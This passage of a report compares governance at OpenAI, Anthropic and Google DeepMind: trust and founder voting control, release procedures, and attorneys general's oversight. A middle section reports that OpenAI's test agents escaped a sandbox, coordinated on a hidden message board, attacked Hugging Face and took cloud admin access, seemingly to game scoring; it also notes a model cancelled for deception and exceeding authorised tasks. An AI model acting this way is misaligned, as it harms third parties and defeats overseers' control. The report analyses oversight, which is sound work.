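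Not For Private Gain has published a list of what it wants the report to cover, including how the SSC learned of safety incidents, what resources the committee has, and how directors handle their two sets of duties. The group also asks whether OpenAI still stands by its Charter promise to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to building AGI, and how it would do so. OpenAI could answer most of these questions without revealing trade secrets. If it publishes only a list of grants and good causes, the report will satisfy the wording of the agreement but tell the public little about whether the Foundation controls the company.

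California Attorney General Bonta's office may know much more than the public does, since it has the right to regular meetings. It has also sued over the Hugging Face attack. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the Foundation and the company as defendants.

### What a stock market listing would change

AP (2026) reported that OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork in June 2026 for a stock market listing. According to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies for investors, OpenAI aims to list by 2027, and Altman has ruled out a 2026 listing because of concerns about AI safety.

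A listing wouldn't by itself end the Foundation's control. Buyers of ordinary shares would have no say in appointing directors, and the company couldn't give them one without the Foundation's written approval. If an underwriter or a large investor insisted on ending the Class N rights, those rights could end only if the Foundation agreed and gave the attorney general 21 days' advance notice. Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI to confirm publicly that these rights, and the SSC's contract with the company, will survive the listing.

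Selling new shares would dilute the Foundation's stake but only slightly weaken its control. If new investors ended up with 10% of the company, the Foundation's 26% would shrink to 23.4%. Removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would then take about 87% of the other shares instead of 90%.

The pressure on directors could change more. If OpenAI were listed, its share price would be public, and the Foundation's endowment could visibly fall by billions of dollars within minutes of the SSC halting a major release. Not For Private Gain already raises the concern that the Foundation's warrant, which pays off only if the share price rises more than tenfold, could lead the committee to favour speed. But a listing would also require OpenAI to disclose more to investors, including its directors' business dealings with the company, which outsiders have so far learned about largely from documents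 in Musk's lawsuit.

The effect of a listing on the staff's power over the board is harder to predict. Employees who could sell their shares at any time would have less reason to fear that a boardroom crisis would wipe out their savings, and some might already have sold. But those who still held a lot of stock would see its price fall as soon as the board dismissed a popular chief executive, and a competitor could still offer jobs to the whole staff.

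## Control by a trust and by founders: Anthropic

Anthropic went public before OpenAI. On 20 November 2026 it finished selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic 2026). The first $81.3 billion had already broken the record SpaceX set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The buyers got almost no control over the company. A group of outside trustees elects most of its directors, and its seven founders can outvote all the other shareholders on nearly everything else.

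### Why Anthropic created the trust

When Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) in 2023, it argued that directors tend to put shareholders' financial interests first because only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them. Customers, staff and suppliers can bargain for protection, but the general public can't, and Anthropic expected AI to affect the public on an unprecedented scale. Its status as a public benefit corporation allowed its directors to weigh the public's interests, but didn't make anyone responsible for ensuring that they did.

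The trust is meant to do that job as "a different kind of stockholder". It holds special stock, Class T, which lets it elect and remove some directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic expected them to leave everyday business alone and concentrate on rare decisions with huge consequences. For example, they could make sure the company's leaders had good reason to check a new model for catastrophic risks before trying to be first to market.

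Most trusts exist to benefit particular people, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. Anthropic's is a purpose trust, which exists to achieve an aim, in this case the same aim as the company's. Its main rules come from Anthropic's outside lawyers, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*:

- Anthropic chose the first five trustees. The trustees now choose their own successors, after consulting the company's directors and chief executive.
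- Each trustee serves for one year at a time, so that the others regularly reconsider every appointment.
- The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably suited to their purpose. The company can refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' confidential information.
- The trust would at first elect one of five directors, then two and eventually three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money.

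Anthropic called the trust an experiment that it was not yet ready to recommend to others. Three years later, in a Lawfare podcast episode about the prospectus, Kevin Frazier and the law professor Roberto Tallarita still discussed the company's governance as an experiment (Frazier, 2026, *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*).

### Trustees, directors and empty seats

The trust has five seats, but it had only four trustees in October 2025, in July 2026 and at the November listing. Lichtenberg lists the latest four:

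- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on national security

Shah is the only one of the original five trustees still serving. The legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was still a trustee in July 2026, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, but had left by late October.

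The board of directors has seven seats. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), on 7 October 2026 the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei, held the two seats that common shareholders then elected. Yasmin Razavi held the investors' seat. Three directors held seats that the trust fills: Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The trust's fourth board seat was empty.

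Narasimhan's appointment on 14 April gave directors chosen by the trust a majority for the first time, before the deadline of September 2027. Kingston, a business ethics professor, asks whether Anthropic has kept its promise of such a majority and answers "Kinda". The majority ended in May, when Jay Kreps, another director chosen by the trust, resigned and left three directors on each side. The trustees had the right to fill the vacant seat but left it empty for about five months, while Anthropic prepared to go public. During that time Amodei, the chief executive, had the deciding vote in any tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

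### Five classes of stock

The listing made this structure more complex. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, describes five classes of stock. The "general vote" in the table covers the matters a company normally puts to its shareholders, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power | Claim on profits |
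|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders, including the founders | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among them | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
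| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

Class N lets Anthropic take its suppliers' money without giving them votes. After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company's stock and Google 13.4%, Zinner reports. Alongside the public offering, Anthropic privately sold $26 billion of Class N stock to seven companies, five of which already sold it chips or computing capacity. If a partner sells its Class N shares to an unrelated buyer, they generally turn into Class A shares, which carry votes. These conversions can't end the founders' majority, because Class A never has more than 49.9% of the general vote, however many shares exist.

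Suppliers can still influence Anthropic through their contracts. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. If Anthropic held back a profitable model, it could therefore lose some of its financing as well as sales, even though Google has no vote on the decision.

### How the structure handles three decisions

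#### Electing a director

The trust elects four directors, although one of those seats needs additional approval. The general vote fills the other three seats, and the founders can win it even if every other Class A shareholder opposes their candidates.

The founders' actual margin is larger, because each of them also owns about 240 million Class A shares. They have pledged to give away most of their stock, but they won't lose the founder share by doing so. Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in how the founders' company votes. Rijo reports that Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities.

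The seven founders need a majority among themselves to use their joint vote. Suppose one has left and the other six are split three to three over a candidate. Their company must then divide its votes in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders divide theirs. If 60% of the Class A votes support the candidate, she also gets 60% of the founders' 50.1%, and wins. Public shareholders can therefore decide an election only when the founders can't agree.

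#### Approving a merger

Under Delaware law, a merger normally needs the approval of the board and then of a majority of the voting power. The four directors elected by the trust could block a merger in the board vote if they all voted against it. In the shareholder vote, the founders could approve or reject a merger against the wishes of every other shareholder.

The trust has no vote on a merger. Before the listing, the company's charter required Anthropic to notify the trustees before taking certain major steps. According to loops, these included transferring a majority of the shares or a sufficiently capable model. An earlier version gave the trustees only five calendar days' notice of a sale or transfer of a majority of the voting power, so if they objected, they would have had five days to persuade their directors or replace them. The OpenAI Foundation has a stronger right, because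 OpenAI can't sell its business without the Foundation's written approval.

#### Changing the trust

The 2023 design offered three ways to change the trust's powers. The trustees could agree a change with the shareholders. They could also agree one with the board, but only until the trust gained the power to elect most of the directors, so that option should no longer be available. Finally, a supermajority of shareholders could make changes without the trustees' consent, and the size of the supermajority required would grow with the trust's power.

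Anthropic defended this "failsafe" by arguing that few people get such a novel structure right on the first attempt. The failsafe also protects investors from trustees who behave unreasonably. Fried and Reiter think Anthropic's structure is better than OpenAI's but doesn't resolve the conflict between mission and money. According to Fortune (2026), the key difference between the two structures is that Anthropic's investors have this failsafe.

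For years outsiders couldn't tell how the failsafe for overriding the trust worked. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of the company's 2024 charter, found thresholds of 75% and 85% of the voting power of particular groups of shares, but these didn't seem to match Anthropic's description of the failsafe. In the September 2026 charter, loops found no way for other shareholders to override the trust. Even converting the trust's special share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as a supermajority. loops concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

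The listing changed who could assemble a supermajority, since the founders have just over half of the general votes and the largest outside investors have none. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a long commentary on the prospectus, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. This would help explain why Anthropic created a class of stock that gives employees votes on a few matters but no money.

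If Mowshowitz is right, the power to abolish the trust has passed from investors to insiders. This helps the mission in one respect, because Amazon and Google couldn't abolish the trust to protect their returns. But the people who run Anthropic, whom the trust is supposed to check, would now hold half of the power to overrule it. The employees are a safeguard if they think for themselves. At OpenAI in 2023, however, almost the entire staff sided with a popular chief executive against the board. Anthropic's employees might well do the same in a dispute between the founders and four part-time trustees whom most of them have never met.

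### When the founders' control ends

The founder share disappears if fewer than three of the seven founders are left in their joint company for 90 days, so up to four can leave without weakening the group's control. If only three remained, any two who agreed would presumably decide how to cast 50.1% of the general vote.

After that, Class A shareholders would elect three directors. The trust's rights have no expiry date, so it would still elect the other four, and Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic from then on. This sequence makes sense if the main danger is that later executives will care less about the mission than the founders do. It gives much less protection against the founders' own mistakes, since the trust is weakest while they are in charge.

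### The argument over the trust's independence

Critics doubt the trust's independence partly because of how its trustees are chosen. Anthropic's board, which included founders, picked the first trustees after a year-long search. Those trustees picked others, and had to consult the company each time. Such a process can pass on a shared outlook for decades without anyone intending it to. One-year terms may add to the problem, because trustees can quietly decline to renew a colleague who keeps causing trouble.

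In the trust's defence, somebody had to choose the first trustees, and Morley and colleagues point out that many nonprofit hospitals also let their boards choose new members. Most of the original trustees have since left, and Bernanke and Fontaine had long careers and reputations before they became involved with Anthropic. The trustees also own no stock in Anthropic, so they face less financial pressure than the OpenAI Foundation, whose endowment depends on the company it oversees.

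A more serious weakness is that few people can hold the trustees to their purpose. The trust agreement lets the company and groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough enforce it. Because the trustees must consider shareholders' financial interests as well as the public's, those shareholders could presumably sue them for being too cautious. People who fear the trustees are too lenient can sue only if they hold enough stock. Delaware's law on purpose trusts covers noncharitable aims, so the attorney general's usual powers over charities probably don't apply.

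Secrecy makes this harder to assess. In early October 2026 neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement was public. The trust appears from the charter to have been a party to the voting agreement, and loops worries that the agreement might oblige the trust to appoint particular directors. Later that month Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust as opaque.

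#### Limited powers and changing expertise

When Bernanke joined the trust, Anthropic (2026) described it as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". But the trust doesn't manage the company and can't order or stop a model's release. It selects directors, and Anthropic says it also advises the board and the company's leaders. The trustees would have to act through the directors they selected, who would then have to overrule the chief executive. Those directors have their own legal duty to balance profit against the mission, and they may disagree with the trustees about what that requires.

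Anthropic intended the trust to work at this distance, and part-time trustees would probably make poor managers. But their influence therefore depends heavily on whom they appoint. Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan are all experienced executives, but none is known for research on AI safety. Anthropic pointed out that Narasimhan has overseen the approval of more than 35 new medicines in a heavily regulated industry.

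The trust has also lost expertise in AI safety. Its first members included Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation. Today's trustees come from global health, national security, economics and physics. Anthropic's prospectus still lists AI safety first among the areas of expertise trustees are supposed to have. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

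The newer trustees bring useful experience. Bernanke led a central bank through a financial crisis, and Stubbs is used to giving governments technical advice on dangerous subjects. Choosing sensible directors also takes good judgement of people more than knowledge of machine learning. But none of the four trustees has a professional background in testing a claim by management that a model is safe. They can ask the company for help, but then they are relying on the people they are supposed to check. Giving the vacant fifth seat to an alignment researcher would be an easy partial remedy.

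#### Public shareholders

Anthropic warned investors that holders of Class A stock "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes. The details of this arrangement are unusual, but its effect is fairly common. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. This doesn't prove that founder control is good for investors, because the most promising companies are the ones whose founders can insist on it.

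*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) argues that the arrangement could protect long-term research from demands for quick returns, but also gives a small group lasting power over the rules for a widely used product. Giving public shareholders so little say probably helps the mission, because most of them will want higher profits. However, ordinary shareholder votes let outsiders remove failing managers, and at Anthropic only the trustees and founders have that power.

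### Whether the trust has ever opposed management

The trust appears never to have opposed Anthropic's management in public. It has appointed directors, but there is no public record of it removing one or objecting to a model's release. Dario Amodei himself announced both the refusal of the Pentagon's terms and the training delay of November 2026, so neither decision is evidence that the trustees overruled management.

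This silence is hard to interpret. The trustees may agree with how the founders run the company, since they accepted the role knowing what the founders believed. They may also get their way in private, and a board that expects an objection may change a plan before anyone has to object. But trustees who did very little would leave the same public record. The seat that stood empty for five months in 2026 counts somewhat against them, because filling it was one of the few things they could do without anyone else's cooperation, and their directors lost their majority while it was empty.

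The creation of the founder share was probably the trustees' best opportunity so far to disagree visibly. The share gave the founders lasting control of three board seats and, on Mowshowitz's reading, a large part in any decision to overrule the trust. Trustees who took their independence seriously might have asked for something in return, such as a veto over mergers or a staff of their own. If they did, neither they nor Anthropic has said so publicly.

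The trustees do have one regular opportunity to speak publicly. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first in a promised annual series, ends with about two pages of commentary from the trust, after the company's own assessment of its progress. Future commentaries could list the occasions on which the trustees asked the board to change course, and what happened each time. This would reveal few trade secrets and would help outsiders judge how much influence the trust has.

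## Who inside a company can stop a model

By the time one of Anthropic's trustees or the OpenAI Foundation's directors hears that a model might be dangerous, employees have usually decided how to test it, how closely to monitor it and whether to continue developing it. A board's power to stop a model therefore depends heavily on what employees do and report.

### How OpenAI decides on a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company judges whether a model could cause severe harm, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company tracks a model's capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research itself. A model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too.

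Suppose a new model does unusually well on hacking tests. The procedure is then roughly as follows:

1. Staff write up the results in a report on the model's capabilities.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders from different departments, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for deeper tests first.
3. Staff write a second report on the planned safeguards. The group recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or changing the plan.
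4. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides.
5. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review the decision and demand more information, and the board can reverse it.

The advisory group has little formal power. The chief executive or his delegate appoints its members for one-year terms, picks its chair and can decide without it. The framework states that the group cannot "filibuster". Its advice may still be awkward to ignore, because OpenAI promises to document the group's reasoning and lets employees ask for a summary. If an executive overruled the group, a director or a court could later find that record.

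The chief executive or his delegate also decides on changes to the framework, after hearing from the advisory group. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, but it must first conclude that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and stay more careful than the rival. The exception is reasonable, since withholding a capability achieves less once criminals can get it elsewhere, but it also means that the least careful developer can lower everyone else's standards.

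The SSC has become much stronger. Carrier Management (2024) reported that when OpenAI created it in May 2024, it could only make recommendations to the board, and Altman was one of the directors leading it. So he was helping to oversee his own decisions. OpenAI later remade it as an independent oversight body under Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The Decoder listed the other members as D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

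The framework is older than the restructuring agreements and doesn't mention the committee's power to halt a release, as Not For Private Gain points out. It also doesn't reflect the split between the Foundation and the company. An employee who relied on it would think the committee reviews decisions and only the full board can reverse them.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the version that took effect in May 2025, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough. They had to show their decision and the evidence to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, but didn't need either body's approval. The officer was Jared Kaplan, one of the seven founders, so requiring a second person's agreement added less independence than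 it might have.

Only Anthropic's board could change the policy, after consulting the trust. This is a better rule than OpenAI's, because the executives whom the policy restrains couldn't rewrite it alone. But the policy still became less strict in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless adequate safeguards were ready, Time reported. The company's prospectus also left unclear who makes the final decision on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board.

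Google DeepMind, the AI lab that Google bought in 2014, leaves the decision to committees inside Google. Its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 allows general release of a model with dangerous capabilities only after a suitable governance body has accepted the argument that the model is safe. The framework names three councils as examples, two at DeepMind and one at Google, without ranking them.

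| | OpenAI (April 2025 policy) | Anthropic (May 2025 policy) | Google DeepMind (February 2025 policy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Staff, and outside experts if the company asks them | Safety and research staff |
| Who decides | Chief executive or delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | One or more internal councils |
| Who can overrule | The board; the SSC under the 2025 agreements | The board, through its general authority | Google's executives and Alphabet's board, through their general authority |
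| Who can change the policy | Chief executive or delegate, subject to the board | The board, after consulting the trust | Google |

Of the three companies, only OpenAI has a committee outside management with an explicit power to halt a particular release. Any board can in principle tell its chief executive to hold back a product, but directors are less likely to try if they have to invent a procedure during the argument.

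### Delays and cancelled releases

Kolter testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that the SSC had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said that its requests for more data before a final review had held up models on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back. This is the best public evidence that the committee uses its powers. However, he gave no details of the models or the reasons, so the delays could have been anything from a three-day wait for a missing test result to a three-month wait for a solution to a serious danger. The lack of resistance may show that managers respect the committee, or only that it has never asked for anything expensive.

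Management itself announced the better-documented delays. In August 2026 OpenAI found early signs that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites this and the break-in at Hugging Face as reasons for slowing down. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company put its largest training run on hold and paused about two weeks of other training.

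Under the framework, OpenAI should halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified what safeguards such a model needs. It had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but hadn't done so. It restarted the big training run on 28 August, and four days later its *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was its first Critical model. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI was improvising its safeguards when it needed them. OpenAI did pause, but it was still working out the conditions for resuming while under pressure to do so.

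At the end of September OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. The system seems to have worked as it should, though the decision may have done OpenAI little harm, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to be careful so soon after the break-in. It isn't clear whether the SSC had any part in the decision.

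Anthropic's delay came at an earlier stage of development. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that the company would put off pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted this. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. One likely reason is that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. The estimate suggests that one company's short pause gives the rest of the world very little extra time, but it doesn't cover how much safer the model will be when training starts, which was Amodei's stated aim.

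### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's procedures faced a much harder test in July 2026, when the company was measuring how well its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) could hack in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the agents got out and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, which went to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible.

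Some OpenAI staff had been warning about security since before ChatGPT came out in 2022, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026). The table covers the months before the attack. Its first row comes from The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), and the rest from Not For Private Gain and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*.

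| Date in 2026 | Event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Months before the attack | Two employees email top executives that OpenAI isn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests | Executives reply that the tests must move fast so that the models come out on time |
| Late May | A team sees agents sharing an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | The evaluation continues |
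| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, which responders trace to the agents | On-call staff decide that the evaluation needn't stop |
| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server | OpenAI rebuilds it, wiping the message board, and resumes hacking tests on 7 July |
| Mid-July | Agents attack Hugging Face over a weekend, taking more than 17,000 separate actions | OpenAI doesn't realise for about a week |
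| 16 July | Hugging Face makes the attack public | OpenAI works out that its models were behind it |
| 19 July | Agents gain administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems | OpenAI discloses its role in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July |

OpenAI's technical report acknowledges that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. The warnings were less clear at the time, because security staff deal with a lot of false alarms and an agent taking a hacking test is supposed to behave like a hacker. This is a better excuse for the decision of 27 June than for the restart on 7 July. By then OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet, coordinate with one another and crash a server, and it resumed testing after only three days.

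The monitors that read a model's written reasoning weren't running on these tests. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. If OpenAI decides how closely to watch a model by estimating how capable it is, it will watch the models it underestimates less closely than it should. OpenAI had foreseen this kind of danger in general terms in April 2025, when its framework warned that a model able to get around sandboxes or monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk.

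Responsibility for these decisions is hard to assign. According to 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times article, OpenAI employees told the newspaper that president Greg Brockman and security chief Dane Stuckey made many of the everyday security decisions, and that Altman wasn't deeply involved. The framework lets Altman delegate decisions, but if outsiders don't know who his delegate was, they can't tell whom to hold to account.

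#### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI let two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from the safety group Redwood Research spend six days on site, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

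METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is about the agents. OpenAI's own report covers the company's response, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), found little reflection in it on the company's decision-making or safety culture. No independent investigator appears to have published an account of why managers let the tests continue. WilmerHale's inquiry into Altman's dismissal was much more thorough.

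#### What the committee knew

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the SSC had heard about the agents' behaviour in May, June or early July. If it had and let the tests go on, its members misjudged the danger; otherwise, either the company failed to tell them or they failed to ask. OpenAI has said only that the committee is overseeing the investigation into the incident. California has since sued over the attack and may be able to find out more.

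A power to halt releases wouldn't have helped much here, because an internal research model that OpenAI wasn't releasing did most of the damage. OpenAI (2025) had described the SSC's job as overseeing major model releases. The restructuring agreements also let the committee review how the company develops its models, so it could probably have asked for better monitoring of internal tests if it had known there was a problem.

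Other developers have the same weakness. Sabin reports that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during testing. Not For Private Gain attributes the Anthropic and Meta cases to an outside contractor's configuration mistakes and describes OpenAI's as the most serious. But in every case, including OpenAI's, the harm came before any release decision.

#### What OpenAI changed

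OpenAI now requires closer monitoring when it trains its most capable models. The new system checks every token (a word or piece of a word) that a model produces, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. It increases the computing power needed by about 20%, which would raise a $500 million computing bill for a training run to about $600 million.

The company first treated the incident mainly as a security problem, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes it to models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The first interpretation may help explain the calm reaction in June, since a test can continue once someone closes a security hole, but a model that keeps looking for holes is a reason to stop the test.

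OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). This would move the checkpoint to training, where the trouble started. However, OpenAI describes full safety cases, like those in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration. The documents will also be much more useful if someone outside the training team can reject them.

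### Bodies that could only advise

Companies have often responded to worries about AI by creating panels of outsiders. In December 2025, for example, OpenAI announced a Frontier Risk Council, an advisory group of experienced security specialists (Coulton, *OpenAI*, 2025). Such panels can catch mistakes that insiders miss, but the company can dissolve them whenever it likes.

In 2019, Google named eight outsiders to an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which was to discuss the ethics of its AI work a few times a year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Google scrapped the council just over a week after announcing it, before it had met. The council would have had no power over products. The employees had no formal power either, but they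 got their way, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

In 2016 DeepMind asked a group of independent experts to examine its work with British hospitals, and gave them a budget and the freedom to publish what they found. The reviewers commissioned outside audits and publicly criticised DeepMind's first data-sharing agreement with a London hospital trust as unclear. In 2018 DeepMind announced that its health team would move to Google, which brought the panel to an end. The reviewers had been well informed, but they had no say in the move.

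DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating with Google for something stronger, a separate legal structure for the whole lab. They wanted it partly because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported that the talks ended in 2021 without an agreement. The founders had already sold the company, so they could offer Google little in return for giving up control. They might have got independence by making it a condition of the 2014 sale, although Google might also have refused the deal or paid much less.

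### What a body needs in order to say no

The SSC has plenty of formal authority, but its members are much less able to find out what is happening inside the company. They depend on the company to tell them about incidents, and the two employees who were worried about monitoring took their concerns to executives who had a release date to meet. The framework lets any employee report a suspected violation, but doesn't mention a way to report directly to the committee.

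The committee also appears to have no staff of its own, and the company's capacity to assess risks is in dispute. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in the same month as the attack. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Members also need to be able to refuse without losing their positions. Altman can replace the Safety Advisory Group's members when their one-year terms run out. The SSC's members are more secure because the committee belongs to the Foundation's board, but most of that board's directors also sit on the company's board, and they could presumably change the committee's membership. A fixed term that only a court or the attorney general could cut short would give members more security. It would also make a bad member harder to remove, but that seems worth accepting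 for a committee whose main job is to make unwelcome decisions.

None of this would have helped on 27 June unless the on-call staff had escalated the problem. They could apparently have stopped the evaluation, but they would have had to justify disrupting work that executives wanted finished quickly. An automatic rule would mean they didn't have to. If an agent reaches the internet without permission, for instance, the test could stop until someone outside the team approves a restart, and the SSC could get a report the same day. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have halted the tests in late May, about six weeks before the attack.

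## Attorneys general and the courts

Nobody outside OpenAI could have ordered it to stop its hacking tests in May 2026. But after the attack on Hugging Face, California's attorney general could demand documents and sue. Every state has an attorney general, who enforces its laws on behalf of its people. The attorneys general of California and Delaware have an extra power over OpenAI because a charity controls it, and they had already used that power to change the company's 2025 restructuring.

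### How charity law works

When people give money to a charity for a purpose, the law requires the charity to use it for that purpose. Suppose donors pay for a children's hospital. The directors can't turn it into a hotel, and if they sell the building, they must still spend the proceeds on sick children. If the purpose becomes impossible, a court can approve a similar one. The same principle applies to OpenAI's nonprofit, so its directors weren't free to give away its claim on the company's profits or its power over the company.

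A charity's beneficiaries are the public. If they could all sue, as the beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can, charities might spend much of their money on lawyers, so American states usually leave it to the attorney general to sue on the public's behalf. The Delaware Department of Justice describes the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit as "all of humanity", so Delaware's attorney general, elected by the voters of a state with about a million people, represents people everywhere.

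Although the nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, California also has authority over it because the state's charity supervision law covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets there. A few other people can sometimes sue, such as a charity's directors, a donor who attached conditions to a gift or, in California, someone with the attorney general's permission.

Attorneys general can demand documents, negotiate conditions and ask a court to block a transaction, as Pennsylvania's did in 2002 to stop a charitable trust from selling the Hershey chocolate company. The threat of a lawsuit is often enough, especially when a deal has a deadline. Investors could have demanded money back from OpenAI if its restructuring had fallen through, so a long lawsuit could have hurt the company badly even if it had eventually won.

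### The review of OpenAI

By October 2025, California Attorney General Rob Bonta had spent a year and a half investigating OpenAI's original and revised restructuring plans, and his Delaware counterpart, Kathy Jennings, had spent about a year on her own investigation. Outsiders could lobby the two officials but had no formal part in the decision. More than 50 organisations petitioned Bonta to halt the conversion and protect charitable assets that they valued at up to $300 billion, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*.

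In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) replied in a letter to Bonta that it was "fully compliant with its legal obligations" and that many of the petitioners' arguments failed on a fair account of the facts. The petition had also raised how far Bonta's authority extended and whether California or Delaware law applied. No court had to decide these questions, because OpenAI and the two states reached an agreement. Uncertainty about the answers probably gave both sides a reason to settle, since either could have lost.

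The attorneys general also used the review to raise other problems. In September 2025 they met OpenAI's lawyers in Delaware and then wrote to the company about a Californian teenager's suicide and a murder-suicide in Connecticut, both involving chatbots. "Whatever safeguards were in place did not work," they wrote (quoted in Value the Markets, *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety*). Later that month, after talking to Altman, Bonta said in an interview that he was "encouraged" by the company's response (Bloomberg Law, *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms*, 2025).

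Under the resulting agreement, OpenAI "will continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others". This is too vague to be much use in court, since almost any measure would satisfy it. The main concessions, which kept the nonprofit in control of the business, were far more specific.

### Why an attorney general may not act

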